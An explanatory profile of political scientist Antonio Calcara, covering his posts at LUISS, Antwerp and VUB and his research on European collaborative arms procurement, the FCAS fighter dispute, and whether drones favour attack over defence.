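# Antonio Calcara: his career and his research on arms procurement, drones and technology competition

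## Who is Antonio Calcara, and what posts has he held?

Antonio Calcara is a political scientist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), where he heads the Technology and Economic Statecraft programme at the Centre for Security, Diplomacy and Strategy (CSDS). According to CSDS's staff page *Antonio Calcara*, he is also a professor at the Brussels School of Governance, the VUB school that houses the centre. Economic statecraft is a state's use of trade, investment and technology policy for security or foreign-policy ends, and his current work in that field examines how the United States, China and Europe compete over chips, cloud computing and artificial intelligence.

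Calcara began his research with weapons, examining in his doctorate and first book why European governments sometimes develop arms together and sometimes separately. In two 2022 articles, he and his co-authors, including the security scholars Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, argued that drones have not made attack easier than defence. In a 2025 VUB interview, *Dr Antonio Calcara to Deliver Inaugural ERC Lecture*, he described himself as "a political scientist, but with a fascination for technology", and said that he talks to engineers every day for his present project.

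### The doctorate and the prize

Calcara earned his PhD in political science at LUISS Guido Carli, a university in Rome. After his thesis won a prize, he told LUISS that he had started the project there in 2015, continued it in Norway on a European Commission grant, and finished it in Brussels, where he did interviews and field research. According to the university, he defended the thesis in June 2019.

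Calcara's thesis was about arms procurement, which covers how a state decides which weapons to acquire, from whom, and whether to develop them alone or with others. He concentrated on the last of those choices and studied collaborative programmes, in which several states jointly develop and buy a weapon, including the Eurofighter combat aircraft, the NH-90 helicopter and the A400M military transport plane. In principle, the partners save money through larger production runs, get equipment that works together, and form closer political ties. But governments also protect their own arms firms and dislike giving up sovereignty in so secretive a field. In his summary of the thesis, *The Decision-Making Dilemma of Arms Procurement Policy*, Calcara calls the outcome a "puzzling mix" of competition and cooperation.

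His fourth case was the European Defence Agency (EDA), the EU body that promotes joint development of military capabilities among member states. Across the four cases, he compared the preferences of Britain, France, Germany and Italy, using documents, earlier research and 30 interviews he conducted between 2016 and 2018. He attributed the differences between the countries to each government's relationship with its arms industry and to the size of the home market.

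Defence was not an obvious topic for a doctoral student in 2015, and Calcara told VUB that "people questioned why I focused on defence at all". While he was writing his thesis, Britain voted to leave the EU, Donald Trump won the American presidency, and the EU started a framework for closer defence cooperation among willing members and a fund for joint weapons research and development. By the time he defended the thesis, joint arms development had become a central question in Brussels.

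Calcara's doctoral thesis won the 2019 Global Strategy PhD Prize, an annual award from the Egmont Institute, a Belgian foreign-policy research institute, and the European Security and Defence College (ESDC), an EU training body. Under the current rules in the Egmont Institute's *Global Strategy PhD Prize*, the award goes to a dissertation in English or French on a policy-relevant question of EU foreign, security or defence policy, and the winner receives €1,000. The ESDC published its announcement, *Global Strategy PhD Prize 2019 Awarded to Antonio Calcara*, on 9 December 2019. The jury especially liked the thesis for combining policy relevance with a grounding in theory, according to the Egmont Institute's announcement of the same title. The jury's chair, Sven Biscop, is a specialist in European defence who also co-edits the Routledge series that published the thesis as a book, so the prize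 and the book are not fully independent evidence of the work's standing.

### Rome, Paris, Antwerp

When he won the prize, Calcara held three posts, according to the Egmont Institute's announcement. He was a postdoctoral researcher in the political science department at LUISS, an adjunct professor at Vesalius College in Brussels and a visiting lecturer at Sciences Po in Paris. In a news item of 16 December, LUISS (2019) instead called him a "professor" at Vesalius and a "visiting professor" in Paris. The adjunct title is probably accurate, since it also appears in the Carnegie Endowment's profile *Antonio Calcara*, which accompanies a book of September 2020.

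Vesalius is a small non-profit college, and its *BA Course Catalogue 2023-2024* (2023) describes it as a member of the Brussels School of Governance alliance. Calcara's connection with the alliance therefore goes back at least to 2019, four years before he joined the School itself, his present employer. No source gives start or end dates for his posts at LUISS, Vesalius and Sciences Po. His CV and the CSDS staff pages list LUISS and Sciences Po as former employers without giving years.

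Calcara then moved to the University of Antwerp, a period that is better documented but still has a gap. On 27 May 2021 the Research Foundation – Flanders (FWO), the region's public research funder, announced 180 junior postdoctoral fellowships. FWO's *Postdoctorale Mandaten 'junior'* (2021) lists Calcara as a recipient, with Antwerp as his host. These fellowships last three years and normally start on 1 October or 1 November, according to the University of Antwerp's *Apply with UAntwerp for an FWO Postdoctoral Fellowship*.

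The author note in a paper on drones by Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2021) already describes him as a postdoctoral researcher at Antwerp in July 2021, though the natural assumption would be that he arrived that autumn. Either he was there earlier on other funding or the note listed a post he had not yet taken up, and no source settles which. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) and *Will the Drone Always Get Through?* (2022), by a slightly smaller group of the same scholars, both give Antwerp as his affiliation. No source gives the date he started there or the date he left.

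### The move to VUB

Calcara joined the Brussels School of Governance on 1 January 2024, bringing a five-year project on technological competition, *Competition in the Digital Era* (CODE), funded by the European Research Council (ERC), the EU's main funder of researcher-led science. *Starting Grants*, VUB's list of its ERC grants for early-career researchers, lists the award under 2023.

It is harder to establish when he took charge of a programme at the centre. An undated staff list, the Brussels School of Governance's *CSDS team*, lists him as a senior associate. When VUB announced his inaugural ERC lecture of 12 May 2025, it introduced him as a research professor and head of a programme then called Geopolitics and Technology. The same name appears in the October 2025 CV that opens Calcara's *Publications List* (2025), and in the profile *Antonio Calcara*, which the Paris think tank Institut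 Montaigne attached to a December 2025 paper. CSDS's 2026 pages instead list him as head of Technology and Economic Statecraft. Neither the CV nor the programme's own page dates or explains the change of name.

CSDS is a research hub whose staff publish studies and policy papers, hold conferences, and talk to officials and companies in Brussels. Calcara's programme, which is as much policy work as scholarship, covers semiconductors, cloud computing, quantum technologies and artificial intelligence. CSDS's *Technology and Economic Statecraft* describes its main concern as how Europe can strengthen its technological position and get governments, EU institutions and industry to work together, with partners in the United States and Asia. In the first half of 2026, Calcara's outside appearances included the *Parliament Magazine*, a business summit and a military studies centre in Copenhagen.

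Nearly all the funding he names in his biographies is public and comes from the ERC, the FWO and the European Commission. The VUB research portal lists three projects under his name. CODE has four collaborators and runs to the end of 2028. A second project, on the geopolitics of artificial intelligence, began in February 2025 and runs to January 2029. The third, a "chips diplomacy" support initiative, had an end date of August 2026. The Italian foreign ministry supported the drone research. Calcara and his colleagues acknowledge this in their 2022 article and state that the opinions in it are not the ministry's.

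### The publications

Calcara's October 2025 CV lists two books and 24 peer-reviewed articles, one of which is strictly a paper for a cybersecurity workshop. These publications fall into three strands of very unequal size.

Arms procurement is the oldest strand of his research. Of the four journal articles he published in 2017, three concern the European Defence Agency: its network of experts, France's and the United Kingdom's dealings with it, and Italy's place in it. The fourth is about how Brexit would affect joint weapons projects. He had already addressed that question briefly in January 2017 on E-International Relations (E-IR), an open-access website for students of world politics. E-IR's *Author profile* summarises his forecast as "business as usual". Later articles in this strand include two with Luis Simón, a colleague at the Brussels School of Governance who has his own ERC project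 on European strategic autonomy. The first dates from 2021, so the two were working together before Calcara moved to VUB.

The main work in this strand of Calcara's research is his monograph *European Defence Decision-Making: Dilemmas of Collaborative Arms Procurement*. Routledge published it in 2020, the year after he defended his thesis, of which the 165-page book is a reworked version. The book has a chapter on each of the three aircraft but none on the EDA, the fourth case in the thesis.

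Calcara's work on drones is the smallest strand of his research and appeared in the most prominent journals. Besides the 2021 paper, it consists mainly of two 2022 articles, one in *International Security* and the other in *Security Studies*, with a short version for the website Lawfare that July. Their central concept is the offence–defence balance, which is how easy attacking is compared with defending, given the best technology of the time. Scholars of war care about this balance because, as Calcara and colleagues explain, a shift towards attack encourages arms races and rewards whoever strikes first. It also sharpens the security dilemma, in which each state's efforts to make itself safer leave its neighbours feeling less safe, so they arm too. If drones did tilt the balance towards attack, their spread to dozens of countries would be a reason to expect more wars.

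Calcara's name comes first on both articles, but the order doesn't show who led the work. In the *International Security* article, Calcara and his colleagues state that their names are listed alphabetically because they contributed equally.

That article was published as *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War: The Enduring Hider-Finder Competition in Air Warfare*, but Calcara's CV lists it as *The Drone Revolution in Military Affairs? A Theoretical and Empirical Assessment*. The journal, volume, issue and page numbers match, so both titles refer to the same article.

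The second book has the same problem. Calcara edited it with Raluca Csernatoni, now also at CSDS, and Chantal Lavallée. The Carnegie Endowment gives the title as *Emerging Security Technologies and EU Governance: Actors, Practices and Processes* and the date as 9 September 2020. The CV's list of books has it as *The European Governance of Emerging Security Technologies*, dated 2021, although the CV's entry for Calcara's chapter has the correct title. The contributors examine how governments, EU institutions and private actors together govern new security technologies in the EU. Calcara's chapter is about the EDA and the European Parliament's defence subcommittee as a coalition in favour of EU defence research. The book's subject falls between his early work on arms and his later work.

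Calcara then turned to digital technology, now the largest part of his output. He began in 2021 with an article on cybersecurity, written with Raffaele Marchetti of LUISS, who also co-wrote the *International Security* article. Since then he has written about European reactions to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, the EU's screening of foreign investment, and cloud computing, and has published several policy papers on chips and AI.

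Calcara kept some of his earlier focus when he changed subject. He had put relations between state and industry at the centre of his explanation of arms procurement, and the cybersecurity article and one of those on investment screening both have "state-industry relations" in their titles. The drone articles are the exception, since they concern what a weapon can do in battle, not the politics of buying it.

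He also still studies procurement. Of his two newest articles on CSDS's staff page, one is about why some EU technology initiatives fail before anyone uses them. The other, *Is This the End of Armaments Cooperation as We Know It?* (*International Affairs*, 2026), is about how software affects joint weapons programmes, the subject he started with.

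## Why do European states sometimes buy weapons together and sometimes alone?

European governments still tend to favour their own suppliers, even though joint programmes promise savings. In his thesis and the 2020 book, Calcara asked why the same governments join one programme and stay out of the next. Other researchers had mostly pointed to pressures on Europe as a whole, such as rising costs and changes outside Europe. Calcara accepts that these pressures exist but denies that they are enough to explain governments' choices, because Britain, France, Germany and Italy faced them in the same years and chose differently. He therefore looked for the cause inside each country.

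### Who decides, and what the firms want

His first variable is the governance of the arms firms, which can be public or private. Calcara judges this by three things other than ownership: how far the government protects its firms, how much the people running ministries and the people running firms form a single network, and whether the agency that buys weapons can resist the industry's influence. Under public governance, where firms are closest to the state, he expects them to "capture" it, so that policy follows their interests. Under private governance, the state keeps enough distance to pursue wider economic and military benefits, even at a national firm's expense.

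The second variable is the size of the home market. Designing a combat aircraft costs much the same whether a country buys fifty or five hundred, so a government with large orders can more easily afford to go alone. In his article *Cooperation and non cooperation in European defence procurement* (2020), Calcara adds that firms with a large home market lobby to keep the technological capabilities they already have, while firms with a small one would rather be competitive in a few parts of the supply chain, where they can hold on to an export niche.

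Governance determines whose preferences shape the decision, and what firms prefer depends on market size. A national programme is therefore most likely where firms have captured a government that buys a lot of weapons.

Calcara examined this in the three aircraft programmes and the EDA, which span the 1980s and the 2000s and differ in how far cooperation went. He used process tracing, which reconstructs a decision step by step to check whether the supposed cause was at work. The method is sensible for studying influence, which seldom shows up in published figures, but anyone he interviewed about a decision made in 1985 was recalling events from three decades earlier.

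The EDA differs from the other cases because an agency has no production line for governments to divide. In an earlier article on French and British dealings with the EDA, Calcara (2017) argued that differences in government–industry relations had long impeded cross-border collaboration, and that scholars of EU defence had neglected these differences.

### France and Italy in the Eurofighter

France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the UK formed a consortium in 1983 to build a "Future European Fighter Aircraft", as Calcara recounts in *The Eurofighter*, a chapter of the book. France left in early 1985 to develop its own aircraft, the Rafale, and that December the other four agreed to go ahead with the Eurofighter.

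The French state had acquired control of Dassault, which made its fighters, in 1981, and many of the ministry's armaments engineers had trained at the same elite schools as the industry's managers. That looks like public governance, so one would expect Dassault's preferences to become French policy. The home market was large by European standards, and Dassault could already design a complete fighter. By the market-size argument, it should have wanted to keep that ability, which it risked losing in a programme that divided the work among five countries. One would therefore expect France to insist on leading the project or to leave it, and France did leave.

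Italy's main aircraft maker, Aeritalia, also belonged to the state, so the theory predicts that the firm's preferences would prevail, as in France. But Aeritalia could not count on enough Italian orders to sustain a modern fighter alone, and it had more to gain from a secure share of a joint one. The theory therefore predicts that Italy would stay in the joint programme, which it did. Since governance was the same in both countries, the theory explains their different choices by market size alone.

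Governance should matter more in explaining Britain's choice, because Britain also had a large market and a firm able to lead a fighter project, yet it stayed in the joint project. Margaret Thatcher's government was privatising that firm, British Aerospace, so British governance can fairly be described as private. But British Aerospace also wanted a joint aircraft, so it is impossible to tell from the British decision whether the state was acting independently of industry or agreeing with it.

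A simpler explanation of the French exit is that France wanted a lighter aircraft than its partners did, and one that could fly from a carrier. If those needs were fixed in advance, they could explain the exit without Dassault's influence. Calcara could reply that a ministry close to its supplier may write a requirement to suit that supplier. Process tracing should help here by establishing whether the requirement or Dassault's influence came first. In the chapter, he compares his explanation with Realist accounts, which start from rivalry between states, and with Liberal ones, which give more weight to domestic interests and shared gains.

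France left the Eurofighter, Britain left the NH-90, Italy left the A400M, and Germany stayed in all three. Governance and market size are features of a country and change slowly, so on their own they can't explain why France left one programme and stayed in another. Calcara's 2020 article addresses this problem, since it covers French, German and Italian policy on the Eurofighter and the A400M, and France left the first while Italy left the second. The point about export niches helps explain Italy's choice. By the time it withdrew from the A400M in 2001, Aeritalia's successor Alenia was developing its own smaller transport aircraft with the American company Lockheed Martin. But this explanation depends more on what a particular firm was making at the time than on the size of the national market.

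The small number of countries is another limit. Two variables with two values each give four combinations, and Calcara has four countries to put in them, which leaves little room for a prediction to fail. In the article, he describes his case studies only as a test of the argument's plausibility.

Calcara's book has attracted little published criticism, and no reply from him is known. P. Kurzer of the University of Arizona, reviewing it for the library magazine *CHOICE*, called it an "excellent study" and recommended it. *Economic insights for a more integrated European defence industry* (2025), from the Spanish research foundation Funcas, cites Calcara for the idea that the size of home markets helps to sort Europe's arms firms into two tiers. The main challenges to his argument come from scholars who explain the same events differently, and from the events themselves.

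### Two kinds of market size

After the book, Calcara made market size the main part of his explanation. It appears in the title of his first joint article with Luis Simón, *Market Size and the Political Economy of European Defense*, which *Security Studies* published in 2021. But market size alone does not explain why France and Germany, Europe's two largest economies, constantly disagree, since both have big markets.

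Calcara and Simón (2025), in *Face to face*, an article that first appeared online in 2024, deal with this by splitting the variable. One "face" of market size covers defence alone, and the other takes in a country's whole commercial and industrial base. Germany is stronger than France in commercial industry and weaker in defence. From this they derive two preferences for each country that look contradictory at first:

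| | An integrated EU defence market | A particular joint programme |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | In favour, since its broad industrial base would gain over time | Wants autonomy for its own firms, to protect them from stronger French ones |
| France | Resists, since Germany would gain most in the long run | Wants efficiency, which would favour its stronger arms firms |

They tested the argument on one market integration policy and one joint programme. The first was the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint research and development. The second was the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a Franco-German-Spanish plan for a new fighter with accompanying drones and a shared data network.

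This is the cleverest version of the market-size argument, because it accounts for a government that is more "European" than its partner in one negotiation and less so in another. It is less tidy than its name suggests, because its predictions depend on how competitive each country's firms are, which is different from how much its government buys. By 2024, the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP) and other observers could already describe years of quarrelling over FCAS, so the argument explains a known dispute and can't be credited with forecasting it.

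### Weapons now or weapons later

The book did not consider what happens when demand for weapons suddenly rises, as it did after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Calcara took up that question with Andrea and Mauro Gilli, his co-authors on drones, in *Short-term readiness, long-term innovation* (2023). They argue that European arms firms face a trade-off between producing existing weapons quickly and developing new ones, because both require the same engineers and money. Governments want more of the existing major equipment soon, but they are also preparing for possible war against an equal opponent, which calls for investment in weapons nobody has yet designed.

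The difficulty is greater in defence because a firm that builds a new production line and then loses its government contract has no one else at home to sell to. The three authors cite complaints from German industry that the government's ammunition policy came without contractual guarantees. They also cite the head of the ammunition maker Nammo, who complained that Europe was slower than the United States, which took a longer view of the market.

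They call the paper a "first illustration" of the trade-off, which is about right, since they don't measure how much a given increase in output reduces innovation. They also concede, after a reviewer raised the point, that innovation can happen in the short term, so "readiness" and "innovation" are partly labels for the short term and the long term. The basic worry has lasted, though. Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, makes a related argument that Europe can achieve both military readiness and independence from the United States, but on different timelines.

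### What rearmament has shown so far

The failure of the joint fighter planned under FCAS suggests that an external threat is not enough to produce cooperation. Euronews (2025) reported that by July 2025 Paris and Berlin both regarded Russia as their biggest long-term threat, had promised very large sums for defence, and doubted American protection. It also reported a French demand for 80% of the work on FCAS. On 8 June 2026 the German government said the two countries had given up on the joint fighter. According to AFP's *France, Germany abandon joint fighter jet project*, a German official said Chancellor Friedrich Merz and President Emmanuel Macron had concluded that Dassault and Airbus would not agree on a joint aircraft. The data network that was to link aircraft and drones would continue.

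This strongly supports Calcara's claim that outside pressure is insufficient. Chatham House's *The FCAS fighter jet looks like it’s dead* (2026) reaches much the same judgement about the effect of the Ukraine war and American disengagement. Threat still explains a good deal, notably why budgets rose. Threat may also be less uniform than the Franco-German case suggests. Marsh, Martins and Mawdsley (2024) list differing threat perceptions among national electorates as one reason EU countries follow national priorities when they rearm.

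The end of FCAS also fits the emphasis on firms. A paper from the Jacques Delors Institute (2026), a think tank, identifies the project's main obstacle as the reluctance of national champions to share control and know-how. The outcome fits the governance half of the book less well. One would expect a French government to defer to Dassault. But Germany's arms industry is mostly privately owned, so on Calcara's argument its government should have been freer to overrule the companies for the sake of a cheaper aircraft, yet it accepted the deadlock.

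Merz may not have wanted to overrule anyone. In February 2026 he said that France needed a fighter able to carry nuclear weapons and operate from a carrier, and added, "That's not what we currently need in the German military". This repeats the 1985 disagreement and supports an explanation based on military needs. But according to the CSDS (2026) brief that quotes him, published by Calcara's own centre, the partners had previously agreed on common military requirements. The difference in needs was therefore known early and didn't stop the project then, which makes it a doubtful explanation for the collapse, at least by itself.

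The theory of relative gains is harder to separate from Calcara's account. According to this theory, a state may refuse a deal that benefits it if a partner would benefit more. Simón applied it to Europe in 2017, and Calcara wrote his own article on it, *Cooperation and conflict in the European defence-industrial field* (2018). Hellemeier and Schilde (2024) note that some national firms would lose if Europe bought fewer types of weapon. The German broadcaster DW has described French worries about German industrial dominance. Relative gains would lead one to expect such worries, but so would *Face to face*, in which each government prefers the arrangement that favours its own industry. To distinguish the two explanations, one would need a case where a government turned down a deal that its own firms wanted because it feared a partner's gain, and FCAS does not provide one.

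Researchers who stress EU institutions have a better argument now than when Calcara wrote his thesis. According to Faure (2025), authority over the defence industry began shifting towards the European Commission in 2019. In May 2025 governments adopted SAFE, which Phenomenal World (2025) describes as a €150 billion loan scheme for joint defence procurement. The European Defence Industry Programme adds €1.5 billion in grants for 2026 and 2027. IAI (2026), an Italian institute of international affairs, regards the programme as the blueprint for the €131 billion that the Commission has proposed for defence and space from 2028 to 2034.

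Two EU directives of 2009 were meant to open up the defence market, but in another paper the Jacques Delors Institute (2026) judges them only a partial success, partly because governments can exempt themselves by invoking essential security interests. Gros (2026) finds in *The limitations of European rearmament* that defence investment remains mostly national despite the new funds.

SAFE may be a poor test of Calcara's theory, which is about joint development, where firms have to give something up. Several governments can order the same existing missile or shell together without any firm giving up the ability to design one, so joint purchasing could grow a great deal without contradicting the theory. The theory also explains less about countries with little industry to protect. Poland, one of the fastest-growing spenders, has bought tanks and light combat aircraft from South Korea, which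 is neither European cooperation nor support for a national champion.

Fighter aircraft are still the best place to look for evidence. Italy has joined Britain and Japan in building one, as expected of a country with a smaller home market. But Cladi and Locatelli (2023), in *Weapon of choice*, explain the same decision with institutionalist theory, which holds that international institutions make cooperation easier. Italy's decision therefore doesn't show which explanation is right.

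Germany might build its next fighter alone. Its home market is growing quickly, and by Calcara's reasoning its firms should now want to build complete systems of their own. In November 2025 German industry revealed a grouping to keep its fighter work together after the FCAS programme. *FCAS*, from the London defence institute RUSI, suggests that larger budgets may encourage a fully national programme, though at considerable financial risk. A German national fighter would be the best evidence yet for the market-size argument. The argument will be weaker if Germany joins another partnership as a junior member while its budget keeps growing.

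## Do drones make attack easier than defence?

In their two 2022 articles, Calcara and his co-authors argue that the drones of that time did not make attack easier than defence, and that nobody had shown the next generation would. They studied armed drones with a take-off weight above 600 kg, mainly medium-altitude, long-endurance (MALE) aircraft such as the Turkish Bayraktar TB2. The TB2 is a small aeroplane with a 12-metre wingspan, very different from the quadcopters and racing drones in much of the footage from Ukraine. Much of the disagreement over whether the articles' argument still holds stems from this difference.

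### The co-authors

Calcara, then at Antwerp, wrote the *International Security* article with four others. Andrea Gilli was a senior researcher at the NATO Defense College in Rome, and Mauro Gilli was a senior researcher at ETH Zurich, the Swiss federal technology institute. Raffaele Marchetti was a professor and deputy dean at LUISS, where Ivan Zaccagnini was a research assistant. Marchetti did not co-write the *Security Studies* article, which appeared at the end of the year. By then Zaccagnini was a doctoral student at LUISS and VUB.

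The Gillis had published on drones well before Calcara did. In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), they argued that drones' industrial, organisational and infrastructural demands limit who can use them effectively. The *Security Studies* article builds on that work but criticises it, along with other studies, for calling drones vulnerable to air defences without explaining why.

The *Security Studies* article acknowledges funding from the Italian foreign ministry and the NATO Defense College, Andrea Gilli's employer. The five *International Security* authors contributed equally, so no view in that article can safely be treated as Calcara's alone. His 2021 article *Contractors or robots?* is about privatisation and automation in future warfare. Both were common in Libya, one of the wars covered in the joint work, where each side had hired fighters and foreign crews operated the drones.

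### Hiding and finding

Calcara, Gilli and colleagues tested three common claims about drones. The first is that drones evade radar and so favour attack. The second is that they are cheap and simple enough to help weak states and rebels against strong opponents. The third is that precise strikes from a distance make close combat on the ground unnecessary.

Their alternative comes from Stephen Biddle, an American scholar of war. In *Military Power* (2004), he argued that firepower had become so deadly by the First World War that armies could advance only by using cover, concealment, dispersion and suppressing fire, and by combining different kinds of forces. He called this the "modern system", and used it to explain why armies with similar weapons perform so differently in battle.

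Calcara and colleagues argue that a similar change occurred in air warfare in the 1960s, as radar and guided missiles let defenders destroy almost any aircraft they could detect. A Soviet missile brought down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960, and Israel lost fifty aircraft in the first three days of the 1973 war. The result is a hider–finder competition, in which each side tries to hide from enemy sensors while finding enemy targets.

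A radar searches the sky by sending out pulses, which reveal its position. An attacker can send decoys to tempt the defender into switching radars on, then jam or bomb them and fly through the gaps. The defender can respond by moving its launchers, keeping some radars silent and linking the rest so that their coverage overlaps. Aircraft have the harder task because the sky offers almost no cover and a plain background, so the five authors give technology more weight in the air than Biddle gave it on land.

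On this account, drones, like other aircraft, need the support of decoys, jammers and skilled crews. Their success should depend on how well each side hides its own forces and finds the enemy's, and they should usually help the side that is already stronger.

*The Drone Revolution in Military Affairs?*, the 2021 draft of the article by Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, said that policymakers should "resist" calls for radical changes to their forces. The published version advises only caution about such calls.

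### Libya

In 2019 and 2020 the UN-recognised Libyan government, backed by Turkey, fought for Tripoli against General Khalifa Haftar's Libyan National Army, backed by Russia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt. Observers recorded more than 1,040 drone strikes between April and November 2019. Haftar's side had Chinese-made drones and Russian Pantsir short-range air defences. Turkey gave the government twelve TB2 drones between May and July 2019, but within a few months Haftar's forces had shot some down and destroyed others on the runway, leaving almost none flying. The government's own guns and shoulder-fired missiles could occasionally hit a drone but couldn't stop Haftar's strikes.

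In November 2019 Turkey sent two batteries of HAWK surface-to-air missiles and its KORAL jamming system. The missiles repeatedly shot down Haftar's drones, while the jammers blinded his air defences and let the government's drones fly again. The government then broke the siege of Tripoli. In May 2020 Haftar's crews got around the jamming by switching off their radars and aiming with optical sensors. They shot down several more drones, but too late to affect the outcome.

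This sequence is good evidence for the theory, because the same model of drone failed and then succeeded as the equipment around it changed. The loss figures are harder to interpret. Calcara and colleagues report that the government lost 22 of its 24 drones between early 2019 and mid-2020, and they treat this as evidence against an offensive advantage. But according to a note in the article, up to six of those losses came in 2019 and sixteen in the first half of 2020, some of them possibly crashes. The government therefore lost most of its drones after the reversal, while it was winning. Heavy losses are weak evidence against an offensive advantage when the attacker can replace the aircraft and loses no pilots.

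### Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh

In Syria, Turkey used about twenty drones in the battle for Idlib in early 2020. Its forces hacked Syrian soldiers' phones to locate them, jammed Syrian radars, and then struck with drones and artillery. When Syrian troops switched from phones to paper messages, Turkey quickly lost much of its advantage. Rebel groups and Islamic State also flew drones, mostly small ones, with little effect on the fighting.

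The 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh is the hardest case for the five authors' argument, because Azerbaijan's drones destroyed Armenian air defences and then attacked the troops beneath them. Armenia relied mainly on Soviet-era missile systems, some of which could not track small targets, and on short-range launchers that could not reach a TB2 drone at its usual height. Its radars and launchers also shared little data. Azerbaijan converted old An-2 biplanes to fly by remote control and sent them ahead as bait. Armenian crews switched on their radars to track them, which revealed the radars' positions. Turkish jammers blinded the remaining radars, so the drones could operate almost freely. The drones did less well once better Russian-made systems joined the defence, but there were few of these systems and they arrived late.

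The battle for the city of Shusha is the article's best evidence on close combat. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces marched for five days through forests and ravines to reach the city, then fought in the streets in fog that prevented them from using drones. Armenia surrendered soon after the city fell. But almost any infantry battle would refute the claim that drones abolish close combat, and the article leaves open whether drones reduce the need for ground troops.

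### How well the evidence supports the theory

Calcara and colleagues worked from news reports, think-tank studies and open-source counts of wrecked equipment, and warn that such sources on recent wars can be wrong or biased. They checked claims against several sources, though this helps less when the sources repeat the same official video or estimate.

A bigger difficulty is that the theory can explain almost any result after the event, because whichever side succeeds can be said to have been better at hiding and finding. To avoid this circular reasoning, researchers would have to rate both sides' skill and equipment before the fighting and then predict the outcome. The article comes closest to this with Armenia, whose old missile systems were known beforehand.

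The finding that drones help the strong has a similar problem. The Libyan government was the weaker side until Turkey stepped in with support that included drones. One could equally conclude that drones helped a side that outside support had already made strong, or that a weak side won with outside support that included drones.

Ethiopia would have been a useful fourth case. In 2021, as Tigrayan rebels advanced towards the capital, the government acquired armed drones abroad and used them to help drive the rebels back. The five authors say that if drones do help the weak, a side should turn to them as defeat approaches, and this is close to what happened in Ethiopia. They could fairly reply that the rebels had little air defence, but that would narrow their finding to the claim that drones do little for a weak side facing good air defences.

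### Small, low and slow

In the *Security Studies* article, Calcara and colleagues set aside who is using the drone and ask whether the technology itself favours attack. They test whether a drone can get into airspace protected by an integrated air defence system, which is a network of radars, command posts, missiles, guns and interceptor aircraft that share data. They distinguish between a change that makes attack easier than before and one that makes attack easier than defence.

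They illustrate the distinction with two hypothetical 100 km cuts in the distance at which a radar detects an intruder. A cut from 300 to 200 km leaves the defender less time, but still enough to react. A cut from 130 to 30 km may leave too little time to identify, locate and engage the aircraft.

The radar equation shows how different the two cuts are. A radar pulse spreads out on its way to the target and the echo spreads out again on its way back, so the energy that returns falls with the fourth power of the distance. If R is the detection range and σ the target's radar cross section, a measure of how strongly it reflects the pulse, then, for a given radar:

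R ∝ σ^(1/4)

By this rule, the cut from 300 to 200 km requires a cross section about five times smaller, and the cut from 130 to 30 km one about 350 times smaller. The article does not do this sum, but the approximate percentages it gives fit the rule:

| Reduction in radar cross section | Reduction in detection range |
|---|---|
| 50% | 15% |
| 95% | 50% |
| 99% | 67% |

Being small therefore helps a drone avoid radar less than one might expect, and MALE drones aren't especially small. The TB2's wingspan is longer than an F-16's. Shape often matters more than size. Three 15 cm squares meeting at a corner can have a radar cross section of 21 square metres when viewed by a targeting radar. Computer simulations put the cross section of American Predator and Reaper drones, viewed from the front, between 0.01 and 1 square metre. But the simulations leave out the camera and the missiles under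 the wings, which both reflect strongly, and a network of radars will also detect the drone from the side.

Flying low helps more, because the curve of the earth hides the aircraft from ground radar. A ground radar can detect an aircraft at an altitude of 10 km from more than 400 km away, but one at 200 metres from only about 80 km. But other military aircraft have flown low to avoid radar since the Second World War, and defenders can counter this by putting radars on masts, mountains or aircraft. Flying low also brings the drone within reach of guns. A typical MALE drone carries missiles with a range of only about 10 km, so even at 200 metres it would have to fly some 70 km in view of the ground radar before it could fire.

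Flying slowly can help a drone avoid detection because radars filter out slow objects, such as birds, to reduce false alarms. But defenders can change the filter, and modern computers can track the many extra objects that then appear. A drone's slow speed also gives defenders more time to respond, which partly makes up for detecting it late. A Reaper cruising at about 300 km/h takes six minutes to fly the last 30 km.

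These arguments are convincing for a complete, modern and alert air-defence network, which is the standard the article sets. Many countries have no such network, and even rich ones leave gaps. In September 2019 drones and missiles hit Saudi oil facilities despite the country's expensive Patriot batteries. Calcara and his co-authors point out that ground-based Patriots can't detect low-flying targets far away, and that Saudi radars reportedly faced in one direction. Both points may be right, but a defender has to close every such gap, because an attacker needs only one.

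### Stealth, numbers and machine learning

Forecasts often assume that drones will improve while air defences stay the same. Calcara and colleagues object to this assumption and consider two ways drones might gain the advantage.

The first, stealth, means cutting the radar cross section by a factor of 1,000 or 10,000. Even the larger cut reduces detection range only tenfold, by the fourth-root rule. Stealth also requires exact design, manufacture and maintenance, so a stealthy drone would lose the low cost that made drones spread. Exporting such a drone would let other states study it and learn how to detect it. Defenders are also developing radars with several receivers in different places, which can catch the pulses that a stealth aircraft deflects away from the transmitter. Machine learning should help pick out weak echoes from the background.

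The other way is saturation, which means sending more drones than the defender can shoot at. The authors answer that defenders can rely on numbers too. A single turret of the German Skyshield system holds 228 rounds, each of which bursts in front of the target and releases a cloud of metal pellets. Jammers don't run out of ammunition, and the authors expect lasers and microwave weapons to help as well. Cheap drones also have to give up range to carry a heavier payload.

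Calcara and his co-authors say that future drones "might very well shift" the balance between attack and defence in the end, so their claim is about the burden of proof. They are right that one can't judge a contest by one side's improvements alone. Their argument is weak on cost. They deliberately avoid measuring the balance by the relative cost of attack and defence, because scholars have found that hard to do, but cost is the main reason to expect mass-produced drones to give attackers an advantage. If each interceptor costs far more than the drone it destroys, a defender can shoot down nearly everything and still run short of missiles or money.

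### Ukraine

The full-scale war in Ukraine began before either article appeared in print. In late 2022, Calcara and colleagues reported that Russia had shot down eight or nine of Ukraine's roughly twenty TB2s in the first part of the war. They quoted a Ukrainian pilot who said the aircraft were very useful in the first days but "almost useless" once Russia had built up its air defences. This fits their argument well. Ukraine came to rely much more on small first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers into the target using a video link.

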